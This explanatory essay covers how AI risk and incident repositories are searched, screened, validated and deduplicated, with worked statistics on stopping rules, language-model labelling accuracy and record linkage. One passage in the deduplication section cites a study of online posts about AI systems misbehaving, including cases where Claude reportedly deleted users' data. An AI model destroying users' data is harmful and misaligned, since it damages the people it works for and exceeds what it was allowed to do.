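A public form on a popular website is bound to attract some weak suggestions, which probably explains part of the fall but can't explain all of it. Extra weak suggestions would not have reduced the number of good ones, so the team would still have accepted 22 out of 78, or 28%. Either fewer eligible documents were coming in, or the team was accepting fewer of them.

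The early recommenders may have used up a backlog. The dates fit this explanation, since nearly half of the December 2024 batch predates 2024 and only one document in the December 2025 batch does. The fall would also result from stricter screening, a shift in the literature towards papers on one risk or one industry, which the criteria exclude, or repeated suggestions of documents the repository already had. These explanations call for different responses, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish them. The team says it keeps a public record of every inclusion and exclusion in its spreadsheet, so sorting the rejected documents by reason would be a good start.

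Recommendations come from people who know about the project, and they may have run out of suggestions while the literature still contains many frameworks that the repository lacks. The fall is therefore not a reliable sign that the repository is nearly complete.

### Estimating what is missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Reviewers can use the same method, called capture-recapture, on documents. Suppose a database search finds 30 eligible documents, a group of experts names 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The experts named 12 of the 30 documents from the search, or 40%. If they know 40% of all eligible documents, then their 20 are 40% of the total, which must be 50:

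estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of documents they share. Together the lists hold 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different documents, so an estimated total of 50 leaves about 12 unfound. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. A standard correction for small samples lowers the total to 49, with a 95% interval reaching about 61, so the lists could be complete or missing about 23 documents.

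The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, meaning that experts are no more likely to name a document the search found than one it missed. In practice, both routes favour famous documents, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose 75 eligible documents exist. Independent lists of 30 and 20 would share about eight of them (30 × 20 ÷ 75), but if fame raises the overlap to 12, the formula still gives 50. The maintainers would believe that they had missed 12 documents when they had missed 37. If the search covers mainly journals and the experts know mainly government reports, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. The estimate also rises if the maintainers fail to notice that a preprint and a journal article are the same work, because they then miss a match between the lists.

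Nobody can do this calculation with the published MIT figures, because Slattery and colleagues credit each document to only one route, which hides the overlaps. The routes were also not independent. The citation search started from documents already in the review, and the team showed experts its preliminary list and asked what was missing, so their answers would hardly overlap with it. Next time, the team could ask experts for their lists before showing them its own and record every route that leads to each document.

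As a quicker check, the team could run its 2024 query again and count how many of the recommended documents it retrieves. The test would be fair only for documents published after the original search, since the older ones are on the list partly because that search missed them. If the query found only a third of the newer documents, the team would know it also needs other ways to find them.

### When to stop calling a repository living

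Cochrane reserves living status for reviews that meet three conditions. The question must be a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence must leave important uncertainty, and new research must be likely to change the conclusions. A review can stop meeting any of these, so authors must state in the protocol when they will end the monthly searches. The review then remains available as an ordinary, dated review. Cochrane also has teams consider beforehand whether they would hand the work over if they could no longer maintain it.

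An AI risk repository is much more likely to stop being updated because it lacks money or staff than because there are no new documents or no uncertainty left to resolve. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that theirs depends on continued institutional support, and they promise to state on the website whether it is still active or has become a static archive. This is a good commitment, and more than many databases offer, but it has no date. A team that has lost its funding or moved on to other projects may never announce that it has stopped.

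The website could deal with this automatically by showing the date of the last full search and replacing the word "living" with "archived" after 12 months without another. Under this rule, the MIT repository's label would have changed in April 2025, although the team was still adding recommended documents and could have said so beside the date.

Maintainers who can't keep a whole repository up to date can archive only part of it. A Cochrane review of treatments for shoulder pain grew too large and was split by type of treatment, and one of the parts was later split again. A repository could likewise keep searching for a few fast-moving subdomains and freeze the rest, each with its own date. Risks that cross subdomains would then be easy to miss, so someone would still need to check the whole collection occasionally.

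## Screening documents and extracting entries with software

Maintainers who repeat their searches soon collect more titles and abstracts than they can comfortably read. Software can rank the records so that people first read those most likely to be relevant, or a language model can screen them instead. Either way, some relevant documents will probably be excluded without anyone reading them, so maintainers need to estimate how many.

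### How ranked screening works

The MIT team ranked its records with ASReview, a free program that uses a method called active learning:

1. Reviewers label a random sample of records as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The program trains a model on these labels and ranks the unread records by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. Reviewers label the records at the top, and the program retrains the model and ranks the rest again.
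4. Reviewers stop once they have met the conditions of a stopping rule, and nobody reads what remains.

The team's first model used word counts. It gave more weight to words that were frequent in one record but rare across the pool, and it used the labels to estimate how much each word changed the chance that a record was relevant. An abstract containing "taxonomy" and "hazards" would probably rank high, while one that described the same kind of work in unusual words could rank very low.

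Ranking records with software saves reading only if reviewers stop before the end of the list. Slattery and colleagues left 9,343 of their 17,288 records unread, or 54%. The share was probably higher among the records that the software ranked, because one author screened all 4,192 records from citations and experts. If the 7,945 screened records include those, the reviewers read only about 3,750 of the roughly 13,100 records from databases.

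### The SAFE conditions

The team decided when to stop by following a procedure that Boetje and van de Schoot describe in *The SAFE procedure* (2024). Reviewers can end the main phase of ranked screening when all four of these conditions hold:

- They have found every key paper on a short list of documents that they already know belong in the review.
- They have screened at least twice as many records as the number they expect to be relevant, judging by the random sample.
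- They have screened at least 10% of the pool.
- The last 50 records were all irrelevant.

The condition based on the random sample adds to the 10% minimum only if more than 5% of the pool is relevant. The share was far lower in the MIT pool, since only 91 records reached the full-text stage. The decision therefore depended on the key papers and the run of 50.

The team had four key papers. Reviewers found three during screening, but the model had ranked the fourth several thousand places further down, which Slattery and colleagues attribute to a bug. Under SAFE, reviewers switch to a different model at this point anyway, in case the first ranked some relevant records too low, so the team switched to a neural network that compares the meaning of sentences. Both reviewers found the missing paper within the first two records. They stopped after another 50 irrelevant records, then checked the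 records they had rejected for mistakes.

The switch worked as intended, and the team deserves credit for reporting the failure. But they noticed it only because that paper was on their list. Any other documents that the first model had ranked too low could be found only with the second model, and the team had no more key papers to test it with. The last check covered only records that people had read and rejected, so it couldn't find relevant documents among the unread ones.

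Boetje and van de Schoot aim only for "a reasonable percentage", whereas the MIT team aimed for 95%. They offer their thresholds as examples and acknowledge that they have not compared SAFE with other stopping rules.

### What 50 irrelevant records in a row prove

Suppose a share *p* of a large pool is relevant. The chance that *n* random draws contain no relevant record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are relevant, a pool of 9,343 holds about 93 relevant ones. A reviewer who draws 50 records at random would still have about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding none of them.

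If a random sample of *n* records contains no relevant ones, reviewers can be 95% confident that the relevant share of the pool is below about 3/*n*. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, comes from setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*, and it works when *p* is small. Ten records in 9,343 is a share of about 0.107%, so limiting the missed records to ten would take a random sample of about 2,800 with no relevant records. The shortcut treats the pool as infinite. An exact calculation, which accounts for the pool shrinking as reviewers draw from it, shows that a sample of about 2,420 is enough to rule out ten or more missed records.

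The MIT team found 21 qualifying documents in its database search, so an upper limit on the number missed also gives a minimum for recall, the share of qualifying documents that the screening found. The table shows the results of the exact calculation for the 9,343 unread records.

| Random records checked, none qualifying | Most that could still be missing | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 540 | 4% |
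| 1,300 | 19 | 53% |
| 2,420 | 9 | 70% |
| 4,210 | 4 | 84% |
| 7,250 | 1 | 95% |

To show 95% recall with 95% confidence, the team would have had to read more than three quarters of the records it had hoped to skip, mostly because so few documents qualify. Only 21 were found, so missing two others would bring recall below 95%.

The last 50 records of a ranked screening, however, are not a random sample. If the model ranks well, they are the most promising of those left, and finding nothing among them is much stronger evidence than finding nothing in 50 random draws. But the run is no evidence about documents the model wrongly ranks low, such as the missing key paper, because they are all further down the list. A reviewer can't tell from the run whether the model has such a blind spot.

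Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested how often a run of irrelevant records leads screeners to stop too early. They simulated screening on 21 finished reviews, 100 times each, with a target of 95% recall. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% of the work on average but missed the target in 39% of simulations. They also tested a rule that switches from ranked screening to random sampling and stops when the sample rules out recall below the target. That rule missed the target in only about 3% of simulations but saved only 15% of the work. A variant that treats the ranked records as if they were random missed slightly less often and saved slightly more work, so a ranking is usually at least as good as chance.

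In a later commentary, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) point out that recall under the 50-record rule could be as low as 53% in the worst 5% of runs. They want every stopping rule to come with a target recall and a stated level of confidence. The MIT paper gives a target but no confidence level.

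SAFE is stricter than a run of 50 alone and has done better in tests. In *To include or not to include?*, Verdonschot, Dilles and colleagues (2026) simulated it on four medical datasets of 3,475 to 16,218 records. With the settings that worked best on three of the datasets, SAFE found every study in those three final reviews after screening 10% to 11% of the records. The same settings found only 87% of the studies in the largest dataset, where 0.08% of records qualified. A simpler model, of the type the MIT team used first, found all of them. The MIT team's pool resembles that largest dataset, since only 0.16% of its database records qualified. Reviewers can't know in advance which model will suit their data.

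For updates, the simplest solution is to screen every record. At the rough estimate of 270 new database records a month, a quarterly search would return about 800, which two people can read in full. Boetje and van de Schoot suggest using the labels from a first review to train the model for later rounds. That would put the best candidates at the top, but a model trained on the vocabulary of 2024 could rank papers with newer terms too low, so the team should still read the whole list.

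### Language models as screeners

A language model can judge every record against the written criteria, so screening needs no stopping rule. Two measures describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of relevant records it keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant records it rejects.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) tested the otto-SR system on 32,357 records from five reviews, using the original reviews' final decisions as the correct answers. Its sensitivity was 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers, and specificity was about 98% for both. The system then repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, with two people checking every discrepancy. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After the human checks, the new data made the results of two reviews statistically significant and those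 of a third no longer significant.

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025) reports a test of six models on material from 23 Cochrane reviews. On a development set of 800 records, the highest sensitivity (the share of relevant records kept) was 100% for a model and 77.5% for a person. The highest precision (the share of kept records that were relevant) was 92.7%, possibly from a different model. Precision would be lower in a real search because the development set was balanced between relevant and irrelevant records. If only one record in 600 is relevant, even an excellent screener keeps many more irrelevant records than relevant ones.

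The MIT team could use such a model to screen its 9,343 unread records. At the specificity Cao and colleagues measured, the model would flag about 200 irrelevant records, along with nearly all of any relevant ones. Two people could check the flagged records within days. The team could also check a random sample of the rejected records to see whether the model had missed a whole type of document.

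The error rates might well be worse than in medicine, because a criterion such as "randomised trial in adults with asthma" is easier to apply than the MIT requirement that a document be mainly about proposing a new classification of risks. But developers have since replaced the models in these studies, and newer ones probably do better. Maintainers can't adopt the tested system, since UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* notes that it had not been released as of 2026. They would have to build their own and measure its errors.

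Clear written rules help both models and people screen records. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, researchers instructed a model to keep a record only if harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. To head off a predictable dispute, the instructions also excluded spyware and ordinary IT failures unless the summary said that AI was part of how they worked. Publishing instructions like these lets outsiders see what the model excluded and why.

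### Why extraction is harder than classification

Once a document qualifies, someone has to copy out its risks or mitigations. The MIT group tried using language models for this in its 2025 mitigation study, reported in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. It compared the models' lists with lists that an author had extracted by hand from the same documents. The models sometimes invented mitigations, merged several into one or left some out. They were more useful for suggesting a category for each mitigation and giving reasons, after which an author accepted or changed the category. The team decided that people should do the final extraction and classification.

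The study gives no error rates, so it's unclear how far the models fell short or whether a newer one would pass. Cao and colleagues report much better results for extraction in medicine, where Otto-SR was correct on 93.1% of 4,495 data points, compared with 79.7% for people. But medical reviewers specify the items they want in advance, so they can see when a field is empty. A framework may contain ten mitigations or 200, so a list can look complete even when some are missing.

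If maintainers require the model to supply an exact quotation and page number for each entry, they can catch most invented entries with a simple text search. Reviewers can also use the quotation to check whether the model has merged two items. To catch omissions, someone has to go through at least a sample of the documents without seeing the model's list.

Classification is easier to supervise because every entry gets a label that a person can check. But a person who sees a plausible label from the model may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one on their own, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the labels are right. An audit should include some entries that people label before they see the model's label.

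### The pipeline behind the AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language-model pipeline to sort cases from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity of harm, and nobody checks each label by hand. The tracker grew out of a tool that Mylius (2025) presented as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The company Arcola AI now runs the pipeline, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents.

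The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts". The published support for this claim is a pilot study, its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers each classified ten incidents in five ways, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on labels. The researchers compared these consensus labels with those from eight models, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

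The experts agreed with each other only modestly. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. "Comparable to two experts" is therefore a low standard for severity. On the AI Act levels, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance.

The comparison also favours the models. Suppose two reviewers give the same label to six incidents out of ten, then settle the other four by adopting two labels from each reviewer. Each reviewer now matches the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matches the consensus on six would equal the reviewers' agreement with each other but do worse than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare the model with each reviewer's original labels, or measure both the model and the reviewers against a consensus from other people.

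After the first round, the researchers tested five clarifications to the AI Act instructions. With all of them added, the model Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications. But the researchers developed the clarifications by studying errors on the same ten incidents, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the sample is small and plans a larger study that reserves some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

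People are already using the labels. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 44,940 severity ratings from the tracker, 30 for each of 1,498 incidents. A large number of ratings reduces random error but doesn't correct a model's tendency to rate one kind of harm too high. According to the AI Incident Database, its copy of the MIT labels was generated automatically. The database still describes 23 subdomains, one fewer than the current taxonomy.

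According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor also uses a language model to label each news article, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. For example, an event with one article labelled as an incident and two as hazards is labelled a hazard. Voting removes some isolated errors, but news sites often rewrite the same agency story, so three articles may amount to one piece of evidence.

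Larger tests elsewhere are more encouraging. Popchanovska and colleagues had two annotators label the responses to AI incidents in 300 records without seeing the model's answers. Pooled across the records, the two annotators' labels had a Jaccard similarity of 0.66, while the model's labels had a similarity of 0.76 with one annotator's and 0.81 with the other's. This is good evidence that a model can label responses, but it doesn't show that a model can rate severity.

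### The RAISE guidance

Medical reviewers have agreed on general recommendations for using such tools, called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). The recommendations are for everyone involved, from review authors to software developers. According to slides hosted by the National Academies in the United States, the RAISE developers began with a survey that drew 164 responses, published a first version in September 2024, and expanded it to three papers in summer 2025. The papers cover good practice, building and evaluating tools, and choosing and using them.

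Cochrane and three other organisations that publish systematic reviews endorsed the aims of RAISE in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng and colleagues, 2025). Under the statement, authors remain responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. According to the UBC Wiki's summary, they must also maintain human oversight, show that the tools don't weaken the review's methods, and fully report any AI that makes or suggests judgements.

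The MIT risk review reports its methods well, naming the software, the models and the stopping condition that the team at first failed to meet. The incident tracker discloses its use of language models, but the ten-incident pilot provides little evidence that the models don't weaken the results. None of these principles sets an acceptable error rate, so each maintainer must choose one and test for it.

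### A validation routine

For the test, two people should first label a set of entries independently, without seeing the model's answers, and then resolve their disagreements. Maintainers can use some of these entries to improve the instructions but should keep the rest for the final test. If they change the instructions after seeing the final results, they need new entries to test again.

Ten entries are far too few to estimate a model's error rate. A model that made no errors on ten entries could still have a true error rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for the unread records. If it made no errors on 60 entries, the limit would be about 5%, and with no errors on 300 it would be about 1%. Any errors in the sample raise these limits.

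Maintainers should report error rates separately for each category and each field, because averages can hide serious weaknesses. The model that Mengesha and colleagues tested did well at judging whether an incident matched their whole question about self-driving vehicles, but on whether the harmful event itself matched, its average kappa was only 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* reports that its measurements are weaker for categories of harm such as algorithmic discrimination than for security flaws. Only 342 of its 6,639 incidents came from the source that covers those harms, so errors in classifying them would barely change an overall accuracy figure.

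Checking the entries that the model put in a rare category shows how many don't belong there but not how many the model missed, so the test also needs a random sample from the other categories. Testing 60 entries for each of the 24 MIT subdomains would require 1,440 entries, almost as many as the 1,506 that the team has classified by type of harm, so it makes more sense for a second person to code everything in the risk database. Automation is more useful for incidents, because new ones keep arriving, and maintainers could test the seven broad domains with about 420 entries.

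They should repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the categories change, and also at fixed intervals if a supplier can update the model without notice. Even an unchanged model can give different answers. When the MIT researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, average consistency ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6. A model can repeat the same mistake, so consistent labels aren't necessarily accurate, but a label that changes between runs is a good candidate for human review.

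Each label should record the model that assigned it, the version of the instructions and the date, because a new model may rate harm more severely than the old one. A chart of incidents over time would then show a rise in severity that never happened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to avoid this by reclassifying its whole incident database with its new model. Maintainers who can't reclassify everything could run both models on the same few hundred incidents and publish the difference in ratings beside the chart.

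## Finding duplicates and linking them

Duplicate rows can make a repository's totals wrong even when every label is right. Two databases may return the same document, several papers or news stories may describe one study or event, and different frameworks may word the same risk differently. Software reliably removes repeated documents, but grouping reports of the same study or event also requires editorial rules. Most errors arise in matching risks, which requires judgement about meaning.

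### The same document from several databases

Records of the same document in different databases rarely match exactly. One may give an author's full name and another only initials, or one may use the date of online publication and another the date of the printed issue. Hair, Bahor and colleagues (2023), in *The Automated Systematic Search Deduplicator (ASySD)*, cite an estimate of up to 79% overlap between two medical databases, PubMed and EMBASE.

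The free program ASySD first looks for pairs of records that match exactly on certain fields, such as title and author, or on the DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign to documents. This step, called blocking, means the program doesn't have to compare every possible pair in detail. It then scores the similarity of the other fields from 0 to 1, using a measure that allows for small spelling differences. If the scores pass set thresholds, it removes one of the two records. Users can have it keep the record from an earlier search, which suits a living repository because nobody has to screen the same document again.

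Probabilistic record linkage replaces the thresholds with the odds that two records match. For each field, *m* is the chance that the records agree if they describe the same publication, and *u* is the chance that they agree if they describe different ones. Agreement on a field multiplies the odds of a match by *m* ÷ *u*, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*). The table shows the calculation for an invented pair of records.

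| Field | Result | Chance if same publication | Chance if different | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Agrees | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 90,000 |
| First author's surname | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.005 | 190 |
| Year | Differs | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.125 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives about 2.1 million. Programs often add their base-2 logarithms instead, which gives a score of 21. The chance that two records match also depends on how rare duplicates are. If a pool of 13,000 records contains 1,000 duplicate pairs, only about one in 84,500 of all pairs is a match. Multiplying those odds by 2.1 million gives about 25 to 1, or a 96% chance that the records describe the same publication. If the surname and year matched but the titles differed, the chance would be only about one in 1,000.

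The calculation assumes that fields agree independently of each other. Two editorials by the same editor, both titled "Introduction", would break that assumption and get too high a score.

### How well deduplication tools work

Hair and colleagues tested ASySD on five biomedical searches of 1,845 to 79,880 records. They compared it with the original human reviewers and with the automatic functions of EndNote and SRA-DM. The table adds up the results for all five searches, which contained 33,079 duplicates.

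| Method | Duplicates found | Records wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| ASySD | 97% | 98 |
| Human reviewers | 95% | 176 |
| EndNote | 76% | 56 |
| SRA-DM | 75% | about 3,600 |

ASySD took less than an hour to deduplicate the search with 53,001 records, while a person took about nine hours. Many of the wrongly removed records shared a DOI with a different work, which can happen when a publisher assigns one DOI to a whole collection of conference abstracts.

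The developers ran this test themselves, but on searches they had not used to build the program. They could count only the duplicates that a person or program had found, so the true detection rates are probably a little lower. ASySD may also perform worse on AI repositories because it relies on page numbers, DOIs and similar details, which many government and think-tank reports lack.

A screener loses about a minute to a missed duplicate, but a wrong removal can lose a document for good. ASySD wrongly removed about 0.09% of the records it should have kept. At that rate, the MIT team would lose about 11 of its 13,171 database records and would have roughly a 2% chance of losing any of the 21 that qualified. That risk is small compared with the risk of leaving 9,343 records unread.

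The totals in the MIT paper suggest that the team may have missed some duplicates. The records from databases and the 4,192 records from citations and experts add up to 17,363, only 75 more than the number of unique records. That is a small overlap for two searches of the same literature, though the team may have removed duplicates before counting.

### Several reports of one study

ASySD treats a preprint and the later journal article as different documents, which is reasonable for screening. But they may report the same study, and counting it twice would distort a review's results. Suppose a review pools four equally precise trials, one of which appears as two papers. If the reviewers mistake these for separate trials, that trial's share of the pooled estimate rises from 25% to 40%. The calculated variance falls from a quarter to a fifth of a single trial's, even though the review includes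 no more patients.

Reviewers file all reports of the same trial under one study. They keep every report because a conference abstract may include an outcome that the article leaves out.

The MIT repository counts related documents separately. Three of its 74 documents, dated 2021, 2022 and 2023, are by Weidinger and colleagues. According to Slattery and colleagues, the 2021 and 2022 papers each cover 13 subdomains and share at least 12 of them. The 2023 paper covers all the subdomains in the 2022 paper plus two more. Twelve documents in the repository mention unequal performance across groups, including these three. Linking the three as one family would keep every row and let readers see that the subject has ten separate sources, or fewer if other documents are also related.

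### How incident databases group reports

The AI Incident Database files news stories and other reports under numbered incidents. An incident can be a single event or a continuing episode, including the lawsuits and investigations that follow it. For example, Incident 1691 concerns a man who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on three boys in Zurich in October 2024. In September 2026, the database's front page featured a German-language story about his trial. Software that grouped stories by publication date would probably separate that story from coverage of the attack.

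Similar events are harder to handle. The database has separate entries for a Kansas police lieutenant and a California police officer who both reportedly used the same company's licence-plate readers to track women. Separate entries make sense because the victims and perpetrators differ, but someone studying misuse of the readers would want the cases linked.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposes that editors collect similar events as "variants" under the first incident that shares their main features. Each variant gets an identifier made up of the database's name, the incident number and a variant number, so readers can still cite it. The name lets several countries run databases without confusing their numbers. Variants would keep thousands of similar chatbot failures from filling the list, but the number of incidents would then be an even poorer guide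 to the number of events.

Incidents already differ greatly in size. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The 12 were six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. Using a model, they estimated that the 2025 incidents represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, presumably almost all from the composite accounts. Editors could prevent much of this confusion by recording whether an entry describes one person, a test or a whole population. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) argues more broadly that metadata limits how useful incident collections are for preventing repeats.

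The OECD monitor groups news articles into events automatically, but a user who combines it with other databases still has to find duplicates between them. *Whose Risks Count?* merged the monitor's records with those of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which produced 9,001 incidents, 6,129 from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two databases combined. Merging two different events by mistake erases one of them, so it is safer to keep doubtful records apart. This raises the totals, so a maintainer who publishes counts should also report how many possible duplicates remain.

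Automatic grouping can also go wrong through chaining. If report A resembles B and B resembles C, the software may group all three even though A and C describe different events. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected online posts about AI systems misbehaving, gives the example of several separate cases in which Claude deleted users' data. The researchers checked every group of three or more posts by hand. They treated a span of more than 60 days and differences in the product, company or technical details as signs of a false link. Their check would miss unrelated posts grouped as a pair, and a 60-day limit would split the Zurich attack from the trial.

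A better rule would compare the date of the harm, the place, the system and the people involved, but the date is often missing. *Whose Risks Count?* matched 1,901 incidents to company filings and dated 865 of them (46%) by the database's own record date because they had no start date for the harm. Editors could reduce this problem by asking for the date of the harm whenever someone submits a report.

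### The same risk in different words

No DOI or date can show that two frameworks describe the same risk. Maintainers can instead use text embeddings. A language model turns each entry into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

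The cosine similarity between two entries' lists of numbers is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. For example, if each entry had only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96. Software flags pairs above a chosen threshold, and people decide which ones match.

Finding matching entries is difficult because there are so many pairs to compare. The 1,725 entries in the MIT repository make 1,725 × 1,724 ÷ 2 = 1,486,950 pairs. Suppose one pair in 1,000 (about 1,487 pairs) is a true match, and a classifier has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It would find 1,413 of the true matches but also flag 14,855 pairs that don't match, so only about 9% of the flagged pairs would be true matches. At a minute per pair, someone would need about 270 hours to check every flagged pair.

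Maintainers can reduce the work by comparing entries only within the same subdomain. This leaves roughly 59,000 pairs to compare, based on the subdomain shares that Slattery and colleagues report. The table's figures depend on two assumptions, that sensitivity is 95% throughout and that 1,200 of the 1,487 true matches fall within a subdomain.

| Pairs compared | Specificity | True matches found | False matches | Share right |
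|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 1,413 | 14,855 | 9% |
| All | 99.99% | 1,413 | 149 | 90% |
| Same subdomain | 99% | 1,140 | about 580 | 66% |
| Same subdomain | 95% | 1,140 | about 2,890 | 28% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it. Two entries about privacy are harder to tell apart than an entry about privacy and one about carbon emissions, so specificity is likely to fall once the easy comparisons are gone. Even so, people would have about 4,000 pairs to check instead of 16,000.

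Comparing entries only within the same subdomain would miss the 287 true matches that cross subdomains. Such matches are likely because the subdomain descriptions overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone develop a weapon could go under cyberattacks and weapons or under dangerous capabilities. There are also 219 entries with no subdomain. Maintainers should therefore also compare entries across subdomains that coders tend to confuse, include the unclassified entries, and check a random sample of the remaining pairs to estimate how many matches they are missing.

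### Why "privacy" is hard to match

Slattery and colleagues give "privacy" as an example of one name used for different risks. Leaked training data belongs in the privacy subdomain, while government surveillance belongs with disinformation and influence at scale. If two entries contain little more than the heading "Privacy risks", their embeddings will be almost identical, and no threshold can separate them. Including each entry's description and the heading above it would help, but some frameworks describe their risks only briefly.

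To decide whether two entries describe the same risk, a reviewer can ask what happens, who does it and what would prevent it. For example, removing personal data from the training text makes a model less likely to leak it, but doesn't stop a government from using AI to track dissidents. The repository's causal codes can also help, since an accidental leak is coded as an unintentional act by an AI system, while surveillance is usually coded as an intentional act by a human. The codes aren't conclusive, because an attacker can also extract training data on purpose.

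Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and treat one risk as two because its names differ. In their mapping of frameworks, Galdon Clavell and colleagues treat their own "PII leakage" (PII is personally identifiable information) as an exact match for IBM's "revealing personal information in output", though the two names share no words. Embeddings can detect similar meanings that a search for matching words would miss.

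Mitigations can also share a name without being duplicates. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* reports that frameworks use "red teaming" and "risk management" for different actions by different people. It places 125 mitigations under risk management, but also cites a survey in which 26% of AI experts answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management. A maintainer who merged those 125 entries because of their shared name would combine actions that have little in common.

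Two entries often overlap without being duplicates. The MIT repository has rows for both categories and subcategories, so a row on privacy in general may include everything in a row on leaks and much more. Reviewers need a way to record that one entry is broader than another, or they will either merge the two or lose the connection.

### What duplicates do to counts

Two of the 13 documents in the mitigation database supply 373 of its 831 mitigations (45%). The document from NIST, the US standards agency, supplies 203, and one from a UK government department supplies 170. A Californian bill supplies ten. Any percentage of entries therefore depends heavily on how those two government bodies divided up their lists.

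Counting documents instead of entries can reverse a ranking. Among the recommendations, data governance has more entries than incident reporting (57 versus 30) but appears in fewer documents (seven versus 11). These figures from Slattery and colleagues show similar reversals in the risk repository.

| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
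| Compromise of privacy | 5% | 56% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% |

Toxic content has the most entries of the four risks, but far more documents mention cyberattacks or privacy. Counting documents rather than entries is fairer because a document with a long list of risks gets the same weight as one with a short list.

It doesn't solve the problem of frameworks that borrow from one another. If *n* sources have an average correlation of ρ between their judgements, they carry about as much information as this number of independent sources:

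effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If we assume a correlation of 0.3, a number invented for illustration, ten frameworks count as about 2.7 independent ones (10 ÷ 3.7). Even without knowing the exact correlation, we can see that ten frameworks may be worth only a few independent ones. A group that examines an earlier list and decides to keep a risk adds some evidence, but less than a group that identified the same risk without seeing the list.

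The way researchers search for documents can bring in more that borrow from each other. For the mitigation database, researchers started with a set of frameworks, followed their reference lists and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations, so documents that cite each other were more likely to be included. Maintainers could record which earlier frameworks each document cites and publish the number of entries, documents and families of related documents for every risk.

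### Keeping the originals and linking them

Galdon Clavell and colleagues observe that the MIT repository lists equivalent concepts from different frameworks separately. They call this "the cost of comprehensiveness" and don't consider it a flaw in a review of frameworks. Their company has its own taxonomy to promote, but the observation is accurate, and the three rows on privacy leaks are an example.

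Keeping the source's wording lets readers check an entry against the original document and lets later coders revisit doubtful decisions. Slattery and colleagues kept it to avoid imposing their own interpretations. If a maintainer replaces three entries with one new sentence, any mistake in that sentence affects all three, and the repository no longer shows the original wording.

Maintainers can keep the original wording and still count duplicates only once if they leave every entry as it is and add a separate list of shared concepts, each with an identifier and a definition. A third table records which entry belongs to which concept, how closely they match, who decided and when. The 2021 and 2022 privacy rows would both match a concept such as "model reveals personal data from its training text", while the 2024 row would be marked as broader. The civil servant who filtered for privacy would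 find one risk, with three descriptions from two groups of authors.

Linking each entry to a defined concept instead of to other entries also makes matching easier. Comparing 1,725 entries with 70 concepts takes 120,750 comparisons, about a twelfth of the number needed to compare every pair of entries. If each entry matched exactly one concept, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right in about 58% of the matches it reported. Chains of loosely similar entries are also less likely to form, because entries are not linked directly to each other.

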